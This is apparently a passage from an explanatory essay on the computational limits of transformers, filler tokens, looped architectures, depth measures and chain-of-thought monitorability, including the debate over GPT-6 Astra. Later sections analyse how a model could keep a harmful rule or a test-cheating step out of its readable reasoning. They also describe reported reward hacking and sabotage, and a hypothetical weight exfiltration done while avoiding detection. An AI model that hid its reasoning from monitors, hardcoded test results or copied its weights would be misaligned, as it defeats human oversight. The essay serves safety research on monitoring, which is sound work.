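Writing out a step has the same effect as that copying. Once the model writes "Spielberg", the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and every layer that recalls birth years can use it. The model needs the written step here because of how training arranged its knowledge, and a different arrangement could remove the need.

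*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence for an additional explanation, that higher layers often fail to use the linking name even when the model has retrieved it correctly. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model took the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that the answer to a later hop is often easier to read from a model's vectors than the answer to an earlier one, even in shallow layers. The words of the question can make a final answer likely before the model has worked out the intermediate facts.

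Detkov and colleagues also gave the models random graphs as lists of links and asked them to name a node at a given distance from a starting node. The graphs had 50 to 60 nodes, with about three links per node. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour correctly 99% to 100% of the time, a node exactly two links away 9% to 40% of the time, and a node exactly three links away 12% to 24% of the time. A node picked at random would be right roughly 14% of the time at two links and 25% at three, so the three-link answers were no better than guesses. The other 12 models followed the same pattern.

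The same models followed chains of three invented facts with at least 94% accuracy. Each link in a chain leads to only one other, but in the graph the number of possible routes grows with each hop, and the model must also rule out nodes reachable by a shorter route. The number of hops therefore measures difficulty only among tasks of the same kind.

### Filler adds width

A chain of thought gives a model extra tokens and also puts intermediate results into them. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, provide only the extra tokens, so they can help separate the two effects.

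Each filler token adds one more vector to every layer. The filler tokens are fixed in advance, so the model can process them all in a single forward pass, and no output from the top layer is fed back into the bottom layer. The computation gets wider but not deeper. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) points out that this keeps the model inside TC0. If the circuit for one pass has *n*³ gates, adding *n*² filler tokens raises that to about *n*⁶, which is still polynomial.

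Blank filler tokens can greatly increase what a transformer can compute within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers with average-hard attention, log precision and polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. Their construction uses one blank token for each combination of positions that a problem involves.

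Suppose a model must decide whether some entry in a list of 12 occurs in more than half of the positions. It gets 12 × 12 = 144 blank tokens, one for each pair of positions *i* and *j*, and each token compares the two entries. In the next layer, each token averages over the 12 tokens that share its *i* and checks whether more than half of them found a match. A further layer checks whether this happened for any *i*. Every problem in uniform TC0 can be expressed as a fixed nesting of such questions, so the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the list.

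Nobody has proved that a log-precision transformer needs the blank tokens for this. London and Kanade's *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* proves that pause tokens (filler) add expressive power at constant precision, when the weights may differ for each input length. Without them, a circuit whose size is a fixed power of the input length can simulate the transformer, and AC0 contains problems that need larger powers. With polynomially many pause tokens, the transformer can solve every problem in AC0. A similar proof for log precision would need lower bounds on TC0 circuits that nobody knows how to prove. The paper adds that a model may need orders of magnitude more pause tokens than input tokens to benefit.

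Filler can also make up for the fact that tokens in text-generating models cannot attend to later tokens. If a question follows a long document, the model computes the document's vectors without using the question. Repeating the document after the question would let the model process the text again, this time using the question. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, for an input of *n* tokens, *Ln* blank tokens are enough for a model with *L* layers to reproduce any computation by a model of the same depth whose tokens attend in both directions.

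### Training models to use filler

Pfau and colleagues tested whether small models can learn to use filler. They trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter transformer on 3SUM, which asks whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every digit place, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three entries add up to 10 in both digit places.

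Attention compares pairs of positions, so triples are harder to check. Filler tokens give the model one dot for each pair of entries. At each dot, the model can add the two entries in one layer and look for a matching third entry in the next. At the answer token, it then checks whether there was a match at any dot.

On lists of six entries, models learned the task with or without filler. On lists of 12, models with filler reached 100% accuracy, while models without it reached 66%, close to guessing, after five times as many passes through the training data. Pfau and colleagues mention an earlier size calculation by which a transformer with 10 million parameters might solve lists of up to 10,000 entries in one forward pass, though they consider that unrealistic because training would have to find the solution. Given that calculation, no theorem accounts for the failure at 12 entries.

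The models learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of their training examples contained written chains that listed the pair sums, which a model can compute in parallel. A model trained only on dots and answers stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14, no better than without filler. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to teach the use of dots in eight of nine runs. Most human reasoning has that form, so Pfau and colleagues doubted that ordinary text would teach models to use filler.

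London and Kanade found a similar limit with parity. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits, and no model beat guessing when trained only on the final answer. They then added extra training targets. The models that did best had one pause token per bit and were trained to predict, at the *j*-th token, whether the string has at least *j* ones, which is the first layer of the threshold circuit for parity. Without pause tokens, models whose tokens could attend in both directions were trained on the same threshold targets and stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Models whose tokens could not attend to later ones were trained on running parities instead and fell to guessing by 100 bits.

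Much of the improvement came from the extra targets. The construction in an earlier section shows that two layers can compute parity without filler, so at these lengths the pause tokens probably made a solution easier to learn. Amiri and colleagues found that dots did not help their transformers learn parity on longer strings.

In a more natural setting, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text with pause tokens inserted at random places. After further training with pauses on nine tasks, the model beat a standard one on eight. The largest gain was 18% in exact-match score on SQuAD, a reading test. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When pauses were used only in the task training, the gains were fewer and smaller, and accuracy on GSM8K fell.

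### Filler in current models

In early tests on commercial models, Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) later measured gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions in open models, but much smaller gains in the larger models it tested. Greenblatt found that recent commercial models benefit from filler without any special training. In one of his results, cited by Brauer and colleagues, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. He also found gains when the prompt repeated the question.

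Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on 1,000 problems per task. The prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without / with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without / with filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% / 57.0% | 71.8% / 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% / 61.7% | 96.0% / 97.0% |
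| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% / 26.2% | 33.2% / 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 99.9% | 98.5% / 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% / 32.7% | 70.6% / 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% / 9.7% | 69.6% / 69.2% |

On arithmetic, only Gemini and the three Claude models gained clearly from filler, and none of the seven open models did. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7%, was for Claude Opus 4.6. Its service doesn't let users insert filler into the model's answer, so the model had to write the filler itself, and the attempts in which it complied may not be a fair sample. The same warning applies to both GPT models. The gains were small compared with those from writing out explicit steps on the same problems.

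The effect also depended on the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, random numbers lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples and raised it when the prompt had ten. In a related model, lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Some of the gain from filler can't come from extra computation on the problem, because in one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from attending to the question and multiplication without examples still improved.

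Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in two open models on tasks that split cleanly into parts. One such task is adding two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without / with filler | Kimi K2, without / with filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of two recalled facts | 21% / 24% | 27% / 36% |
| Last letter of a two-hop answer | 61% / 70% | 69% / 75% |
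| System of equations | 31% / 61% | 18% / 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, and scrambled sequences did worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

The logit lens converts a vector from a middle layer into a token as if the vector came from the last layer. For sums of two facts, it showed one fact at the early dots, the other at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not.

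They also copied the stored vectors at the filler positions from one question's run into another's, using questions that added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. The model therefore uses information stored at the filler positions, though copying it usually wasn't enough to produce the first question's answer.

On the equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So filler gave the model more positions for the same shallow computation, which agrees with the theory that it adds width and not depth.

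Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler can help with a goal that the output doesn't mention. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%, and its accuracy on the other multiplication problems stayed the same. This condition takes little computation to check, because a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd. When the condition was that the product leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, success rose from 8.7% to 10.0%, which was not a significant gain.

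## Models whose depth is not fixed

Filler tokens make a forward pass wider but not deeper. Other designs deepen the computation between two tokens. Some run the same layers several times in a loop. Some use recurrent blocks, which pass a hidden state from each token to the next, and others feed a vector back into the first layer in place of a written token. The bounds on a forward pass apply to these models only if the extra depth stays constant as inputs grow.

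### Layers in a loop

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it picks a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. It runs its 22 layers twice, so each token goes through 44 layers of computation while the model stores weights for only 22. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers of computation per token. Looping saves memory but little computation, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers.

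Some designs vary the number of passes by token. The Universal Transformer of 2018 computes a halting probability at each position after every pass and stops updating a position once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. A maximum number of passes still limits its depth.

In circuit theory, running a model's layers in a loop a constant number of times is the same as adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof turns a 100-layer model into a circuit of depth 903 + 200*s*, where *s* is the depth of a summing circuit. Four loops make the depth 3,603 + 800*s*. Neither depth depends on the input length, so the looped model is still in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it also fails on long enough lists of even shuffles of five objects.

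Looping can still greatly increase the length at which a model fails. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line for trained models gives about 235 shuffles for 22 layers and about 5,600 for 44. The second figure is an extrapolation, because their models had at most 24 layers. A looped model also has fewer weights than a model with 44 separate layers. Still, two loops could be enough for a task that one pass fails at every length a user cares about, even though the asymptotic class is unchanged.

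The class of solvable problems changes only if the number of loops grows with the input. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, prove that *T* loops solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to *T* can solve. They assume log precision, and they allow the vector width to grow polynomially with input length and the weights to differ for each input length. A constant *T* gives TC0. With *T* proportional to log *n*, the model can multiply any list of shuffles. The log-depth construction described earlier is a loop of this kind because it repeats the same eight layers once per round.

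### Loops compared with written steps

The number of steps a model must write out grows with the total number of operations in a computation, while the number of loops through its layers grows with the computation's depth. For example, a model can multiply 1,024 permutations by writing 1,023 products one after another, or by multiplying neighbouring pairs in parallel, which takes ten loops.

The looped model is faster but has less memory than a written chain, because it doesn't lengthen its text and so has only *n* positions in which to store intermediate results. Xu and Sato therefore assume that the computation never has to hold more than order *n* values at once. A written chain doesn't need this assumption, because each token it adds provides more storage.

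They then compare equal numbers of loops and tokens. As explained earlier, a chain of order log *n* tokens leaves a model in TC0, so a chain of (log *n*)² tokens amounts to log *n* shallow rounds. For 1,024 items, 100 written tokens amount to ten rounds, while 100 loops amount to a hundred. If deeper threshold circuits are strictly more powerful than shallower ones, as theorists conjecture, the looped model can solve more problems at this count. With polynomially many of either, the difference disappears, since a circuit of polynomial size can't have more than polynomial depth.

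Xu and Sato also describe an advantage of written chains over looped models in estimating how many solutions a problem has. Some counting problems have fast randomized methods but no known fast deterministic one. If no fast deterministic method exists, a model that samples its tokens can make the estimate, but a looped model can't do it with polynomially many loops. This advantage comes from the sampling. Their looped model is deterministic by definition, and one that also sampled its tokens would have the same source of randomness.

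So the circuit theorems don't show that a looped model must write out intermediate steps if it can run more loops on larger problems. The argument for needing reasoning tokens depends on the model's architecture as well as the task.

### Hidden states that skip the text

In a recurrent network, information can pass from layer to layer and from each token to the next, and each new token can add a step to the computation. Such a network can therefore perform 100,000 sequential operations while reading 100,000 tokens, without generating any.

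A model can run recurrently without being deep in this sense, because some step-by-step computations, such as a running total, can be rearranged into a tree. Mamba, a popular alternative to attention, can be rearranged this way. Sheffield and colleagues point out that software usually runs it token by token, although an equivalent parallel computation has only a logarithmic overhead in depth. They put Kimi-K3, a large open model with a related design (DeltaNets), in the same category, with a somewhat larger overhead.

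Meta's COCONUT replaces written steps with hidden vectors. The model feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer as if it were the next token. After 1,000 such steps, it has done 1,000 forward passes in sequence with no readable text in between. Each vector also carries far more information than a written token, which carries about 17 bits.

A looped transformer can also belong to this group. Each pass normally stores its own keys and values, the vectors that later tokens attend to. The first pass at a new token then reads only what first passes produced at earlier tokens, so information moves only upwards through the layers. If all passes share one store, the first pass at a new token can read what the last pass wrote at the previous token. The longest path then runs through every pass at every token, so the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Raschka reports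 that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the store between passes. This halved the memory needed, but the model performed worse, and they released the version with separate stores.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Counting layers doesn't work well for comparing such designs, because it isn't clear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose circuit depth instead. Their circuits work on ordinary numbers, and each gate either combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a function to a single number. Each gate adds 1 to the depth, so adding *n* numbers takes a tree of depth log₂ *n*, rounded up.

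The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function with size polynomial in the number of weights. The size limit excludes very large lookup tables.

Opaque serial depth is defined on a circuit that represents a whole run of the model. People can read some points in this circuit, such as the prompt and the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation leading to any readable point from other readable points.

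Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input number, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output number. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four inputs) | 1 | 4 |
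| Output | 1 | 2 (four inputs) | none | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

All four neurons in a layer compute at the same time, so the number of neurons affects the total only by changing the length of the sums. With eight neurons per layer, each sum of eight would take three rounds, and the total would be 11.

In the same network, running the second hidden layer twice raises the depth from 9 to 13. Running the whole network ten times, with each output fed back in as the next input, gives a chain of depth 90. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read each of the ten outputs, and 90 if they can't.

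For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the hand calculation gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* for a text of *T* tokens. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, log₂ *T* is 17 and the bound is 11,662. Text length has little effect on the bound, partly because most attention layers in this family look back over only a fixed window. In Gemma 3 1B, only 4 of the 26 layers attend to the whole text.

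The general formulas show how much designs can differ. Here *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of entries per vector, *T* the total number of tokens and *C* the number of hidden reasoning steps. The looped formula uses Sheffield and colleagues' multiplication rule. The last column sets *L* = 100, *D* = 4,096, *T* = 131,072 and *C* = 10,000 and ignores constant factors, so only the ratios between its values are meaningful.

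| Design | Opaque serial depth, up to a constant | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer that writes text | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 2,900 |
| The same, with the stack looped twice | 2*L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 5,800 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1.6 million |
| Hidden vectors in place of written steps | *LC*(log *T* + log *D*) | 29 million |

If a model can store hidden vectors in a lasting memory and read them back in later conversations, no formula in *L*, *T* and *D* bounds its depth, because each stored item can build on earlier ones.

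### What an upper bound leaves out

A bound of 11,662 does not mean that Gemma 3 27B performs 11,662 steps of reasoning in a forward pass. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one circuit that works and measure its depth, though a shallower one may exist. Their automatic calculator gives 14,856 for the same model, mainly because it follows the software's order of operations and misses some obvious savings. For example, it often counts adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in a sum the model already computes.

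The calculator also needs only the architecture, not the trained weights. A copy of Gemma with random weights has the same bound as the trained model, even though it can't do anything useful. When Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers without its 246 tokens of working, the model's bound did not change. The bound describes how much serial computation a model can do, and how much of that capacity it uses depends on training.

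Most of the counted depth also comes from adding up the thousands of products in each matrix multiplication, which is nothing like reasoning. An extreme case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model that normalizes a small table of numbers by a repeated procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Sheffield and colleagues count a depth of 100 for each normalization, or 12,200 in total, which is the largest part of the model's depth. But each normalization takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so no hidden reasoning can happen there. They regard this as a flaw in their measure.

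An upper bound on circuit depth can show that a model can't do a task in one pass. Gemma 3 27B can't do a task in one pass if every circuit of reasonable size for that task is deeper than 11,662. Such a task is hard to find, because nobody has ruled out that every problem in P has circuits of logarithmic depth. Multiplying shuffles, the task that theorists understand best, takes only 17 rounds of pairing for a list of 131,072 shuffles.

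### What counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends on which points in the computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests for this but formally define neither. The first is whether people can use the content at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The second is whether training pushed that content towards human-like text, without strong pressure in another direction.

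Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, turn the second test into a stricter rule. Their measure is called NLS depth, and they first posted it in September 2026. A point counts as readable under three conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there during its initial training. Code, images and other models' reasoning text all qualify.
- The outputs are limited to tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few special markers with a fixed meaning.
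- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its hidden vectors.

They add that training must not backpropagate through the readable point, since that would tune the tokens as if they were hidden vectors. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this, because its training signal starts at the token.

| Change to a model | Effect on NLS depth |
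| --- | --- |
| Reasoning text becomes garbled during ordinary training | none |
| Training folds written steps into the forward pass, as Deng and colleagues did | none |
| A diffusion model revises a whole draft at once, passing on only tokens | none |
| The full stack of layers runs *k* times per token | multiplied by *k* |
| Hidden vectors replace written steps | multiplied by the number of steps |
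| The model reasons in new tokens that never had a human meaning | multiplied by the number of steps |
| The model stores hidden vectors and reads them back later | grows with the longest chain of stored vectors |

The first row is deliberate. The rule depends on where the tokens come from, so a company can work out a model's NLS depth before training it, and the result stays the same if the text later turns into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring monitorability separately. They also considered requiring legible text, but worry that companies would then train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest.

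They also change the arithmetic. A gate can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. "Polynomial size" has no clear meaning for a single network, so a fixed limit is easier to apply. For an ordinary transformer, this gives roughly

NLS depth = *L* × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. With 100 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries and 131,072 tokens, that is 100 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 8,200.

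Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. The first figure is lower because Sheffield and colleagues fit two 16-bit values into one gate input, merge consecutive operations into one gate, and compute normalization factors alongside other work. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable, and they advise companies with secret architectures to report depth as a multiple of a known model's.

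No open model that writes its reasoning in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Looping a model's full stack twice doubles its depth at once.

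### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

These measures became a public issue just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. That week, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique called recurrent depth had improved the model and would lead it and similar models to reveal less of their thinking. Kahn, in Fortune, describes the technique as looped layers in part of the model. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), The Information's report compares it with a published design in which the model repeats computation for one token at a time. In that account, no hidden state passes between tokens beyond what ordinary attention provides.

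Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, went further and linked Astra to "neuralese", a term for reasoning in hidden vectors. But every transformer computes in vectors between tokens. As Raschka notes, reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written chain of thought. A deeper pass may reduce the number of written steps a model needs, and a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

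OpenAI has disclosed little about the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on X that the depth of the computation graph of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He promised to share more details of the architecture later. He also wrote that reasoning text was getting harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra does not mention loops. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought.

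Pachocki's statement doesn't settle whether Astra is looped. Raschka thinks it probably is, but points out that a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so Astral Codex Ten illustrates the statement with invented figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. It also gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. The data pass through eight layers, which is no worse for monitoring than building an eight-layer model.

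Pachocki's statement uses GPT-4 as the baseline, and Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still be consistent with the statement.

If the statement is right, Astra's depth is constant and the asymptotic theorems apply to it exactly as they did to GPT-4. But the theorems don't specify the input length at which either model needs to write reasoning tokens.

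### What the critics fear

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, whose main worry is that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and could raise it later with little or no extra training. An ordinary transformer doesn't allow this because its number of layers is fixed once training begins. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, is a precedent. Its developers ran it with 64 loops, although training rarely used that many.

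Other evidence suggests that high loop counts may not be worthwhile. The Nanbeige team found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Ouro uses four loops. The largest looped model so far, with 20 billion parameters, uses two, according to an AI-written literature summary that the post's author requested. None of these models is close to Astra's size, so how looping works at that scale is an open question outside OpenAI.

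Several experts also told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further, until nobody could follow how the models reason. Before Pachocki's statement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Geoffrey Irving questions whether a bound like Pachocki's is worth much. He says circuit complexity experts he has consulted agree that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is "a fake bound". The shuffle example supports this, since a hundred layers is far more than a tree needs for any list that fits in a context window. On this view, GPT-4's depth was already too great for the theorems to show much about what it had to write down, and doubling that depth makes little difference to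 the argument.

It could affect what the model can do, though. The post's author, who worked on the study of time horizons without reasoning text described earlier, reports that in open models the horizon doubled with about every 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. The author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects loops to help less than new layers.

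Tests of Astra without reasoning text show a jump in its time horizon. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics, while the paper's author would have expected five to nine minutes from general progress. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training and that the institute had little time for the tests. In a separate run on tasks from the same time-horizon study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) found that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. With so many benchmarks at the ceiling, the curve used to estimate the horizon no longer fits well.

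Loops could explain this jump, but so could better training or leaked test questions. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and first author on the monitorability paper discussed at the start, attributes Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* expresses doubt that this explains the whole drop, because it is larger than earlier trends would predict. The number of loops and tests of the same model at different loop settings would help settle the dispute, but OpenAI has published neither.

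## Whether needed steps are readable steps

Even if a task needs written steps, catching a model planning harm also requires that the steps be understandable and contain the plan. Korbak and colleagues connect the need for steps to their readability by comparing written steps to working memory, which holds a person's intermediate results during a long calculation. An ordinary transformer has to use the text this way when a serial computation is long enough. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the same text and flag anything suspicious.

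### The argument in premises

The argument has five premises and an intermediate conclusion, and theorems support only part of it.

| | Claim | Support from a theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Between two written tokens, a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in sequence. | Yes, if the number of layers is fixed |
| 2 | Severely harmful acts take more sequential computation than that. | None for any real harmful act |
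| 3 | A model that carries out such an act must therefore pass part of the computation through its written tokens. | Follows from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | People, or a model they trust, can understand those tokens. | None |
| 5 | The tokens include the part of the computation that reveals the harm. | None |
| 6 | The monitor notices it. | None |

Opaque serial depth puts a number on the limit in premise 1 for a particular network. Premise 2 would need a proof that some dangerous task is too deep for one pass, but the existing proofs cover tasks such as multiplying long lists of permutations. Korbak and colleagues instead base their argument on the kind of work that severe harms involve. A model that wanted to copy its own weights off a company's servers, for example, would have to plan ahead and avoid detection. They think many of the worst risks are probably like this, but they call it an open question.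 Some dangerous acts take almost no reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes decisions. For example, an agent with access to a hospital's records could delete them with one command.

Korbak and colleagues combine claims 1, 3 and 4 in the "externalized reasoning property". Under this property, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and humans can by default understand it. They don't assert premise 5. They write that even on a hard task, the chain could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

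### What a necessary chain can leave out

Theorems about written steps concern the length of a chain and the accuracy it makes possible, and both can stay the same when the words change. For example, it is easy to make a model that writes "banana" for the card order ACDEB. A transformer has one table that turns tokens into vectors and another that scores every token as a possible next output. If neither of two words occurs in the prompt or the answer, swapping their entries in both tables makes the model write each word in place of the other, and all the arithmetic in between stays the same. No theorem about length or accuracy can therefore show that a model uses the words in its chain in their ordinary sense.

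Expressivity results even provide some evidence against premise 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can, in principle, carry out computations hidden in ordinary-looking text. They also point out that a readable token is only a snapshot of part of the computation. In the division example, a reader can recognize every numeral in the chain 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 but can't tell from the chain alone that the model is tracking remainders on division by 3.

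Premise 5 can fail even when every word has its usual meaning. Suppose a model assesses loan applications by adding up a year of transactions, which it can do only by writing out a running balance, and then rejects everyone from certain postcodes. Checking a postcode against a short list takes one lookup, and the pass that produces the decision can attend to both the postcode in the prompt and the final balance. The chain is accurate, easy to read and necessary, since the model couldn't assess anyone's finances without it. But the written balances are the same whatever the postcode is, so the chain contains no trace of the postcode rule.

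The same gap remains when a theorem guarantees that the chain is necessary. If the model had to multiply a long list of shuffles instead of adding up transactions, then, assuming the usual conjecture, the Necessity theorem of He and colleagues would limit how accurate it could be without the content of the chain. But the model could still apply the postcode rule in its last pass. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar in the experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, sometimes replying "N/A" to odd products without writing any reasoning about whether they were odd.

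### Evidence that models write down what they are doing

In practice, models have often been surprisingly open about misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models exploited flaws in their training rewards, manipulated data or followed malicious instructions, and wrote things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. One explanation is that companies usually train reasoning models to produce good final answers, without directly rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself. This puts little pressure on models to make their reasoning look harmless, though Korbak and colleagues warn that training can still influence it indirectly.

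Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had difficulty hiding their reasoning from a monitor on tasks they could do only with written steps.

Readability is separate from necessity, and researchers have started to measure it separately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes one score for legibility and another for coverage, which is roughly whether the text contains the expected reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring as a series of five conditions. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the model's actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the chain must add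 something beyond what watching the model's actions provides.

Some of these conditions are getting weaker. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without a chain of thought, which makes premise 2 harder to defend. They also mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. Google DeepMind says that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones but that its reasoning is still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". These are the companies' own assessments, and Davies and Bearman note that outsiders can't easily replicate them.

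### Four levels of necessity

In many demonstrations of failed monitoring, a model follows a hint in the question but doesn't mention the hint in its reasoning. The model could have answered without written steps, so a common explanation is that it settled on its answer first and then rationalized it. If that were the whole explanation, the problem would disappear on tasks that need written steps.

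Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that it doesn't. They argue that "necessary" is too coarse a category, because a model may need its steps for the task without needing them for the thing the monitor is looking for. They call that thing the monitored property. It could be whether the model cheated, or whether a patient's age affected a diagnosis. Their four levels, with their hypothetical example of a model that cheats on a programming task, are:

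| Level | What must be true | The programming example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing. The model may be able to answer without steps. | The task is easy, and so is the cheat, which is to write the expected test results into the program. |
| 1 | The model needs steps to reach its answer. | The model needs steps to understand the task and realize that it can't solve it. The cheat itself takes no further reasoning. |
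| 2 | The model can't process the monitored property separately from the steps. | The model implicitly considers cheating at several points in its work, but no forward pass is specifically about it. |
| 3.*m* | Processing the property takes at least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it. | The cheat is so complicated that the model has to plan it over *m* passes. |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels above it in the table. The loan model with the postcode rule is at Level 1. A circuit theorem about a task can establish at most Level 1, because it concerns only what the model needs to get the answer right.

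### Patient sex in a thyroid diagnosis

Their main experiment tested the open model Qwen3-8B on a medical dataset from 1986. The model sees up to 22 facts about a patient, such as age, medication and hormone levels, and chooses among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers made it answer immediately and measured the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. They counted written steps as necessary only if this probability was below 1%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so in these cases the model did much worse than chance when it had to answer immediately.

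The researchers then measured how much each fact mattered. They sampled a large number of chains with the full patient record, and more with the sentence containing one fact removed. Suppose the model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of chains when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then the patient's sex made the difference in at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%. In general, the minimum share is

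*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

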